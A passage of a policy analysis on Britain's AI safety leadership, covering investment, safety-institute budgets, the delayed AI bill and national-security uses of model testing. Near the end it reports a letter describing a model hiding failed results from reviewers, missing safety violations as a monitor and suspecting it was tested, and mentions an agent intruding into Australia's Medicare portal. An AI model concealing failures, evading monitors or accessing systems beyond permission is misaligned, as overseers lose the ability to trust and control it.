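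Britain again ranked third in private AI investment in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put investment at $12.4 billion in China, $5.9 billion in Britain, $4.4 billion in France and $4.3 billion in Canada. Britain also ranked third in total investment since 2013, with $34.1 billion. It ranked second in the number of newly funded companies, with 172 to China's 161.

But the American total was now 48.5 times the British one. In March 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion, more than all British AI companies had raised in thirteen years. Britain's lead over France was only $1.5 billion, so one very large French deal could have put France ahead. Britain also ranked third partly because of its size. Israel, with about a seventh of Britain's population, attracted $3.6 billion.

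The index counts financing such as venture capital, so it probably excludes Google's internal spending on DeepMind. It also leaves out Chinese state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

Britain can fairly claim third place in private investment, but that ranking is almost no guide to its ability to find a dangerous flaw in a model.

### What became of the £900 million for computing

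In March 2023 the British government committed about £900 million to an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, and to the AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for researchers across the country. Ministers later chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale machine.

In August 2024, the newly elected Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, including the Edinburgh machine, saying nobody had budgeted for them. It partly reversed the decision in the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years. The chancellor pledged up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, so adding up ministers' announcements would count the Edinburgh computer twice. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* also listed a twentyfold expansion of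 the AI Research Resource.

The UK's AI Security Institute says on its website that it has "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. The institute doesn't own these computers and shares them with other researchers, so their total value gives little idea of how many chips its testers can use on a given day.

The institute may not need a supercomputer for most of its tests. Closed models run on the developer's machines, and the long hacking test described earlier cost about $85 a run. But testers need their own chips to run large open-weight models, examine their inner workings or train experimental models to study how bad behaviour develops.

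### What governments spend on safety institutes

These budgets are hard to compare because some governments report an annual figure and others a total with no dates. In mid-2024, *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, from the central banking think tank OMFIF, found no published figure for Japan. The Australian figure comes from the blog hey.paris, which reported the government's November 2025 announcement.

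| Body | Sum | Period | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, 2023 | £100m | Not stated | Initial funding for the team that became the UK institute |
| UK institute, regular budget | £66m | Each financial year | The institute, which lists its access to public computers separately |
| UK institute, 2025 Spending Review | £240m | Several years | The institute |
| UK institute, October 2026 Budget | £120m extra | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |
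| Wider British package, October 2026 Budget | About £500m | Not stated | The institute's £120m, plus cyber defences and protection for public services |
| US centre | Up to $10m | 2026 fiscal year | The centre |
| Canadian institute | C$50m | Five years | A coordinating office, research grants and government research projects |
| Australian institute | A$29.9m | Not stated | Establishing the institute |
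| Japanese institute | Not disclosed by mid-2024 | | |

The UK institute has by far the largest budget on these figures. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one. Canada spends about US$7 million a year, not far below the American centre's budget, although Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the US economy.

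The British figures differ. The Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, but in November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office described the new Budget money as "on top of £200m" from that review. The lower figure may reflect three years of funding at £66 million a year, which would total £198 million.

The American figure probably understates what the government spends on testing. It leaves out the National Security Agency's part in reviewing models, and that agency's budget is secret. Congress set the centre's share as a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the wording as "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, but "up to" $10 million for the centre.

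### The £500 million in the 2026 Budget

The Prime Minister's Office said the £500 million would go to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, listed the security measures separately:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats
- £120 million for the UK institute
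- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield"
- £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls
- £24 million for cyber security in public services

These add up to £479 million, so the £500 million is probably their total, rounded up. The UK institute, which gets a quarter of the money, and the unit for rogue agents clearly belong to frontier AI safety. The rest is harder to classify. Better cyber security protects a hospital equally well whether or not attackers use frontier models, and the government would have good reason to pay for it even if frontier AI did not exist.

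The same Budget also included industrial spending. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies; £60 million for a scheme to buy research and development; and £18 million for a chip design academy. Even the Cyber Shield includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies, so part of the safety money is also industrial policy.

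### The UK institute's budget against one OpenAI contract

For comparison, Stanford HAI reports that in September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing power with the cloud company Oracle, starting in 2027.

1. The UK institute's regular budget is £66 million a year. That is about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million.
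2. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day.
3. $89 million divided by $164 million is 0.54 of a day, or about 13 hours.

The institute's annual budget would pay for about 13 hours of one developer's contract with one supplier. If the government spent the entire extra £120 million in a single year, the combined budget would pay for about a day and a half.

The comparison has limits. The contract is a plan for future spending, and OpenAI may not spend it evenly or in full. Much of the computing power will go to serving customers, which a safety institute does not do. The £66 million leaves out the value of the public computers the institute can use. Most importantly, checking a model costs far less than building one, so there is no reason to expect the two budgets to match. A fairer comparison would be with OpenAI's spending on its own safety testing, but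 developers do not publish comparable figures.

The gap between public and private investment still limits what an institute can do. It cannot train a frontier model to see how dangerous abilities emerge, so it has to study small models or rely on what developers choose to reveal about training.

### How the size and type of budget shape an institute

A small budget pushes a government towards coordinating research rather than conducting it. Suppose each technical employee costs £200,000 a year, including pension, equipment and office space. The UK institute could employ a hundred of them for £20 million and have £46 million left for computing, outside specialists, grants and its other staff. The US centre's $10 million would pay for about 37 such people and nothing else. With a budget of that size, a government may do better to pay existing laboratories for research, as Canada largely does.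 The hey.paris blog argued that Australia has to choose between a research organisation and "a policy shop", and fund it accordingly.

In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the US centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that proposal too. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

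Computing power can come from the state or from companies. The British plan for the biosecurity laboratory includes up to £200 million in "model credits", or prepaid use of AI models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is twice the laboratory's public funding. HM Treasury presented the credits as "a vote of confidence" in British leadership. They probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they give the laboratory good models. But a government that relies on two developers for a biosecurity laboratory has another reason to avoid disputes with them, even though its safety institute has to test their models.

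The length of funding also matters. The UK institute advertises "long-term resourcing commitments", which allow it to repeat the same tests for years. It funds outside researchers by project, for example through its £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. Project grants suit questions that a university team can answer in a year or two, and they let the institute drop a weak line of work without dismissing staff. They are a poor way to pay for testing, because a new model may be released soon after a grant ends.

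### Whether spending the most is a form of leadership

Sunak's 2023 claim that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government still appears to be true, at least among governments that publish a figure for their institutes. A budget is better evidence of leadership than a minister's statements, because outsiders can check it and the government has to give up something else to pay for it. Other countries also benefit when the money produces free tools such as Inspect, so funding a large share of the world's public research on AI safety can reasonably be called leadership.

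The objection is that budgets measure effort rather than results. The two institutes' counts of their work, more than 40 evaluations in the United States and more than 30 models in Britain, are not directly comparable, since one evaluation may take an afternoon and another two months. But the counts are no evidence that eight times the money buys eight times the testing. Britain's spending also did not protect its access to American models in June or September. Nobody has established how much funding is enough. Obernolte, who wanted to multiply the US centre's budget by ten, admitted that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

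The objection is weaker when applied to very small budgets, because an institute that cannot afford a testing team will not produce test results, however well it manages its money. A government that spends more than that should be able to show what the spending achieved, such as flaws that developers fixed before release because its testers had found them. The UK institute has published examples of such flaws, but not a yearly count that Parliament could compare with the £66 million.

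## Attracting AI companies

Ministers hope that leading on safety will bring AI companies to Britain and so offset part of the cost. In June 2023 the government cited the companies already in London as proof that Britain was fit to lead, which is an ability reason. It also expected leadership to attract more of them, which is a benefit reason. On this reasoning, companies bring expertise, expertise makes the country a credible leader, and leadership attracts more companies.

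How much an AI company's presence in Britain helps a safety institute depends on what the company's staff do there. A research laboratory gives the institute people to hire and consult, while a sales office gives it very little, though a minister can cite either as a sign of confidence. Each new arrival also gives ministers more to lose by upsetting the industry, so a country can become less willing to regulate AI even as its ability to do so improves.

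### Why leading on safety might attract companies

Ministers from both main parties have argued for AI safety mostly on the grounds of trust. Viscount Camrose, AI minister under Rishi Sunak, told a UK Parliament committee that people would adopt AI only if it was trustworthy, and called safety "a necessary precondition to innovation". Kanishka Narayan, the current AI minister, made much the same argument to a parliamentary committee. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed that the benefits of AI depend on trust. Using OECD estimates of productivity growth, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion to economic output each year.

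That is a good reason to make AI safe, and it explains why British banks and hospitals would use AI, but it doesn't explain why a developer would move to Britain. A company in San Francisco can sell to customers in Leeds who trust its model, and Britain would still get most of the productivity gain.

Skilled staff attract AI companies more directly, because developers open research offices where they can hire researchers. A safety institute adds to the supply when it trains people who later join companies, but until then it competes with those companies for staff. Most of these people also come from universities that existed long before the institute.

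Predictable rules could also attract companies, because a business deciding where to put a laboratory for ten years wants to know what the law will require. But an institute without regulatory powers doesn't make rules, so a country can be very good at testing models while companies remain unsure what its laws will require.

Physical proximity to government testers is the weakest of the claimed attractions. It helps when engineers on both sides need to solve a problem together, but testers normally access models over a network, and Anthropic has worked with the UK institute for years from its base in California. Proximity probably matters more to small testing firms, which share methods and staff with the institute.

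### Offices and investment since 2023

The timing of the first arrivals suggests that Britain's safety leadership did not attract them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both chosen London by the end of June 2023, when the British taskforce was about two months old and the institute did not yet exist. OpenAI praised the city's talent when it announced the office, its first outside the United States. Both companies' choices support the ability reason instead.

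It is harder to tell whether the UK's safety work helped attract later deals. In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI under which the company would explore investing in British data centres and share more technical information with the UK institute. In September, during President Donald Trump's state visit, American technology companies pledged to invest £31 billion in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Much of this was for data centres, whose location depends heavily on electricity, land and nearby customers, none of which a safety institute provides. The memorandum is more revealing because it combined investment and safety cooperation in a single negotiation. Officials who want a company to build a data centre and also give them access to its unreleased models have two reasons to keep the talks friendly.

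Other countries attracted similar deals under stricter law. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France in February 2025, six months after the EU's AI Act came into force. In November 2025, three months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich. These cases make it hard to argue that binding rules drive AI companies away from countries where they otherwise want to operate. They don't show that regulation attracts companies, because France had plentiful nuclear power to offer, pledges are not the same as spending, and companies need salespeople near their customers regardless of the law.

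### What companies can threaten

A company that dislikes a proposed law can threaten to close its offices, cancel a data centre or keep its newest models out of the country. Closing a London office would not exempt a developer from a law on models sold in Britain, so a developer that closed one over such a law would be doing it to punish the government or warn others. Withholding a model would avoid the law, but the developer would lose its British customers. Either threat can influence ministers even if no company makes it, because they can anticipate it.

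The wish to attract AI companies may explain why Britain chose an institute without regulatory powers. Sunak gave another reason in October 2023, when he said that Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand. That was a respectable reason to begin with testing, but it also suited a government that was trying to attract companies, so the two motives were hard to tell apart in 2023. The wish to understand AI first should weaken as the institute learns more, but the wish to keep companies happy should not, so the later history of the promised AI bill is better evidence of the government's motives.

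### The bill promised in 2024

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Jones (2026) points out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that the new government was already more tentative that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

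The bill would have required developers to submit their models to the UK institute for testing. Ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas 2024, but in early 2025 they delayed it until at least that summer. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, citing three Labour sources, reported that ministers were reconsidering the bill because of Trump's opposition to regulation and had become wary of discouraging investment, particularly from American companies. In mid-2025 they postponed it again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

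By December 2025 Narayan was telling MPs that the government's approach to AI laws would "balance growth and safety". In the same debate he promoted an "AI growth lab", where regulators would relax selected rules so that companies could test new products (Parallel Parliament, 2025). *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, said that 20 months had produced "no bill, no consultation and very little comment", and called this an economic mistake as well as a social one. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

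The summer's incidents with AI agents put pressure on this position. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson said in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". On 19 October the government tabled its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, the amendment could reach foreign developers. If an energy company relies on an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, order tests and impose sanctions if the developer refuses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that much of the detail would come later, in secondary legislation and after consulting industry. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, as Business Quarter's *Cyber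 notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) noted.

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a separate law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that the risks would not go away if Britain simply passed a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. His main worry was that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

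Ministers reportedly delayed legislation in early 2025 because they feared losing investment, but by December 2026 they were delaying it because they feared losing the models themselves. The new fear is more serious, since British companies and public services depend on foreign models and need them to find weaknesses in their own software. But avoiding legislation had not protected Britain, which had no such law when it lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, or when the White House asked companies in September to hold new ones back. Reynolds could answer that a law would give companies their own reason to withhold models, in addition to anything Washington does, and officials have a similar fear about the institute's early access. That is possible, but it is a prediction about how companies would react to a bill whose terms nobody has published.

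Reynolds's position also fits poorly with the cyber bill. Ministers have ruled out a general duty to submit models for testing, but they are seeking a broad power to order tests. They may intend to use the power only in emergencies. A developer deciding whether to expand in London might still prefer a fixed duty, because it could work out what the duty would cost.

### "Currently illegal" to train a frontier model

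At Labour's conference in September 2026, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a loose term for AI far beyond human ability that has no legal definition. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model". He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) put these claims to lawyers in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*.

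John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought the minister was "overstating the position under English law". Developers train models on vast amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. In Britain they may do so lawfully if they own the material or have a licence. Getting licences on that scale is difficult and expensive, which Buyers took to be Narayan's real point. A developer who trains without them may infringe copyright but is unlikely to commit a crime, so the owners of the material would have to sue.

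Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading British case on whether training infringes copyright. The nearest is a case that Getty Images, a photo agency, brought against Stability AI, which makes models that generate pictures. Getty alleged that Stability had copied its photographs to train its model, but dropped that claim after accepting there was no evidence of training in Britain. It also dropped its claims about the pictures the model produced. The High Court rejected a remaining copyright claim because the model did not store copies of Getty's works.

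The case exposes a gap in Narayan's argument. Copyright law may discourage a company from training models in Britain, but researchers in London can design a model and train it in another country. The model can then be offered to British users, or used against British targets, from abroad. Complying with copyright law also doesn't make a model safe. A developer with all the necessary licences could lawfully train a model that helps people make weapons, and a developer that trained a harmless poetry generator on unlicensed books might lose in court.

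The claim about infrastructure has a different weakness. The shortage of data centres is not much of a safeguard, because the government is spending money to end it. Narayan put Britain's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said he wanted more by the end of the decade, to give the country some "sovereign capability". His figure seems to be low, since the science ministry estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024. Forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. These totals include data centres that do ordinary computing and could not train a frontier model.

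The statement also weakens the claim that Britain is an attractive base for AI companies. If Narayan is right about the law, a developer can't do its central work in Britain, and the government's nearly £500 million for building AI "on British shores" conflicts with its own copyright rules. If he is wrong, there is no ban, and his reason for doing without a bill fails. On the most sympathetic reading, Britain can be a good place to research, test and sell AI without being a place to train the largest models. Most of what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do in London fits this reading.

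Britain may not lose much by giving up on training advanced AI models. University of Surrey researchers argue that a country with limited resources gets more protection per pound from basic security for critical infrastructure than from training such a model.

### AI assurance as an industry

Britain can profit directly from AI safety by selling AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. It can do this without a home-grown frontier developer, and the Commons business committee thought Britain could lead the world in exporting these services.

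According to government figures cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, assurance accounts for 12,500 British jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and with the right policies the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

The first two figures are estimates of what already exists, and they are consistent with each other, implying about £80,000 of output per job. They cover more than frontier AI safety. Checking a bank's lending software for errors would count, as would testing a frontier model for hacking skills. The 2024 estimate behind the figures covered 524 firms, of which only 84 specialised in assurance.

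The figures also don't show what safety leadership achieved. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the jobs to an "organic ecosystem" that grew up around the UK institute and the Bletchley Park summit. But the institute was only a year old when the government published the estimate, and the three organisations they name, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Apollo Research and Faculty (founded in 2014), all predate it. The institute may have helped them grow, but the total includes a good deal of work that would exist without it.

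The forecast deserves much less trust. To grow from £1 billion in 2024 to £20 billion in 2030, the industry would have to expand by about 65% every year. Britain's AI sector as a whole has recently grown faster than that, so it is not impossible, but assurance alone would then be worth more than the entire sector was in 2024. In November 2024 the government forecast £6.5 billion by 2035. The later forecast is about three times as large and, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's dating, is for five years earlier. It also depends on policies that the government has yet to carry out. An official could reasonably use it to argue that the market might become large, but not to plan a budget.

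Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK institute help the industry grow. It would develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a standard tool, which would lower costs for new firms and give an advantage to British ones whose staff already know it. It would also help define what firms must be able to do before they test AI for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body, UKAS, could then certify those that qualify. An £11 million government fund already supports new assurance technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that their proposals would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff.

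The proposal makes good use of what the institute has already built, and would give it useful work if it lost access to unreleased models again. But it also creates a new risk of capture. An institute that wants British assurance firms to succeed might set requirements that suit them, or hesitate to say that one of them had missed a dangerous flaw. Keeping certification with UKAS reduces this risk, as long as the institute does not also choose which firms to promote.

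Deciding which firms are British could also be difficult. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want domestic firms to do the most sensitive work, but Accenture, a multinational consultancy based in Dublin, agreed in January 2026 to buy Faculty.

A bigger obstacle is weak demand for AI assurance. Auditors have steady work largely because the law requires companies to have their accounts audited. Without a similar duty for AI, assurance firms depend on customers who choose to pay for tests, and a developer in a hurry may not. Ministers hope to support these firms, but they postponed a bill that might have brought the firms customers because they didn't want to discourage AI developers.

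### Do clear rules attract companies or drive them away?

The best evidence that regulation can delay or prevent AI releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider such delays when designing AI rules.

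Release delays did Britain little harm. It never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, while the EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay any public releases in Britain or the EU.

The same study also supports the idea that clear rules help. Most of the trouble came from data protection law, which is broadly similar in Britain and the EU. Companies still held back fewer models from Britain, and the researchers thought this was probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. Delays also became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators had made the law clearer. So the text of a law may matter less to companies than knowing what it means. But the comparison can't separate the effect of clarity from that of leniency,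 because British regulators seem to have been both clearer and more lenient.

The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model, but its data ended before the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable. It also measured where companies released models, which is a different decision from where to put a laboratory.

South Korea is more comparable to Britain than the EU is, because it is a single country with a medium-sized market. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, including safety duties for developers of the largest models, and the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025 and Anthropic announced one the following month, both knowing that the law was coming. The South Korean government has suspended fines for at least the first year, and the law doesn't require developers to hand over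 models for government testing before release, so the South Korean case doesn't show whether Reynolds's specific fear is justified. It shows that a country roughly Britain's size can legislate on frontier AI and still attract the companies that develop it.

Advocates of clear rules can fairly say that Britain has not tried their approach. Since 2024 its government has promised binding regulation, postponed it twice, described advanced training as already illegal, asked for a broad power to inspect foreign developers, and ruled out a frontier AI law. A company could not learn from any of this what British law would require of it in 2028.

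## National security and public protection

A government has people to protect even if its country has no AI research, companies or investment. Hospitals, power grids and benefits offices run on software that an attacker can reach from anywhere. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, called keeping citizens safe "the main job of any government".

### A duty to one's own citizens

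A government may lead on AI safety because it has a duty to protect the public, even if it gains nothing by doing so. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government spoke of a global duty but did not explain why that duty fell on Britain in particular. The British government clearly has a duty to protect British citizens, but every other government has the same duty to its own people, so this duty gives Britain no special claim to lead.

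The duty to protect the public is a more direct reason to build expertise at home than to lead abroad. A minister who has to decide whether to take a hospital's computers offline needs advisers who know what current AI models can do. Those advisers do not have to be the best in the world, and hosting a summit would not help them advise on that decision.

A small country could rely partly on Britain's published test results, which are free. But those results would not show how well a model could attack that country's own tax system, and Britain could stop publishing them. The duty to protect the public probably requires at least enough staff to understand foreign findings and apply them at home, which is much less than a full testing institute.

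The need to protect people at home does not by itself explain why a government should lead abroad. In a speech on 12 October 2026, Narayan argued that developers distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can be "an isolated island". If the danger comes from abroad, agreements with other governments can help protect people at home, which is a good reason to take part in international work. To explain why Britain should have a prominent role, Narayan returned to the country's "capability" and the trust it had built, which are reasons based on its ability to lead.

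### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the UK institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose subjects would include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

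| Subject | Remit in 2023 | Remit after February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included, with help from defence scientists |
| Loss of control | Included | Missing from the announcement, confirmed ten days later |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | No dedicated team | Included, with a new team |
| Bias | Included | Excluded |
| Misinformation | Included | Not mentioned |

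Kyle (2025) insisted that the institute's work would not change, writing in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Most of the institute's early tests concerned security, and the director of GCHQ had advised the taskforce that preceded it. But The Independent recalled that Sunak had promised an institute that would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. So the government narrowed the official remit, even if the staff's daily work changed less.

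Some observers thought the institute had also stopped working on the risk of future AI getting out of control, and Fortune (2025) asked the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, why. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said this risk was still within the institute's remit, because danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

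### Claude Mythos Preview

Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to the model. The institute tested it on long simulated attacks, like those described earlier, and on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulations, and described the model as a step up in a field that was already advancing rapidly.

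People disagreed at the time about how much Mythos had changed, and Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, pointed out that the institute had an advantage because it had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tests.

The results also exceeded the institute's forecasts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The length of the hacking tasks that models can finish grows about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster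 trend. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, but its November letter suggests a trend. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute found the strongest models released since February had improved faster still.

On 15 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, warned business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of work that had "previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services, citing the institute's evaluation and urging them to keep investing in cyber defence.

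The government therefore had its own evidence within days, and a regulator could use it to advise companies. This is a strong argument for governments to employ their own testers. It is less clear whether the companies that received the letters improved their defences.

### The factory inspectors

Narayan's October speech compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate with a staff of just four. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and presented the UK institute as the modern equivalent.

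The comparison supports spending money on expertise, but it also shows a weakness in Britain's arrangements. In 2026 the country has more than a hundred technical experts but no frontier AI law for them to enforce, the reverse of its position before 1833, when it had factory laws but nobody to enforce them. The institute still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, whereas a factory inspector could enter a mill without the owner's permission.

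### The letter of 29 November

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

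According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the letter also cited Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It cited OpenAI's estimate that its use of research agents in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The letter also reported worrying behaviour by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs.

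Together, these findings support the letter's central argument. If AI does more of the work of building AI, development speeds up and people see less of it. Developers might use other models to monitor the work, but a model that misses violations or conceals its failures is a poor monitor. This is why de Zoete and Burnikell warned that capabilities could outpace oversight, although they were highly uncertain.

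Their uncertainty was justified, because the companies supplied the figures for AI's share of research, and those figures do not measure how much faster the research is going. A system could lead many small experiments while people still made the important decisions. An institute whose budget depends partly on the size of the threat also has some incentive to stress it, although its directors could have made a much more alarming case than they did.

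The letter also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only "once it is already under way". If so, a government that waits for proof will act too late. The same argument could justify almost any precaution, so the strength of evidence needed should depend on the burden the precaution imposes. Weak evidence is enough to justify more testers and a rehearsed emergency plan, but a ban on training new models would need much stronger evidence. Britain has mostly chosen measures that impose little burden. Burnham set up a cabinet committee and proposed international principles, but a week after the letter the business secretary rejected a law on frontier AI.

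### How security changes institutions

A government that wants AI safety to support economic growth might put its AI safety institute in an economics ministry and publish almost everything. If security is the main purpose, the institute needs closer links with intelligence agencies, more secrecy and staff who can respond to an emergency.

The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. This lets both sides combine the institute's knowledge of what models can do in tests with the agencies' knowledge of what attackers are doing in practice. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Laboratory tests could not have shown this increase, but he gave no totals, and some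 of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

Some secrecy is necessary to avoid helping attackers, but it can also hide a weak test or a finding that embarrasses a minister. Companies also withhold information. When Burnham appeared before MPs, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe. The government was more open with the November letter, which it published the day after Burnham received it.

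Publishing findings in general terms can preserve most of the benefit. Ofcom needed a public finding to cite when it warned telephone companies about Mythos, but not the details of any attack. Parliament could let a few MPs see the results the institute keeps secret, as its Intelligence and Security Committee already sees the work of the intelligence agencies.

Incident response requires different skills from testing. An evaluation can take weeks, while a response team may have hours to find out what an AI agent has done, cut off its access and warn the people affected. In October Narayan said the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital and culture ministry (DCMS) on ways to contain such incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A central monitoring service had already helped cut the time government bodies took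 to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the planned duty to report serious AI incidents would achieve little unless organisations could see what their AI agents were doing. A duty to report an incident within a day does not help until someone notices it, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal.

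The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions showed the value of preparation. In the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham said that officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan" and taken services offline as a precaution. Regular payments continued, but people could not make new claims online. Investigators had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data. Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

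### AI in the cabinet

In July 2026, Burnham's government broke up DSIT, the AI Security Institute's ministry. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that this put ministers under pressure to explain their funding and strategy for AI. Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, and Burnham gave him a seat at the cabinet table. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

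Kendall had already been a full member of the cabinet with AI in her brief, so the seat is a smaller promotion for AI than it may appear. But she had also been responsible for the rest of science and technology, while Narayan can concentrate on AI. He said the appointment followed from the government's "first responsibility", keeping the country safe. In a letter to Byrne in September, Narayan (2026) had likewise called the public's safety and security the government's "overriding priority".

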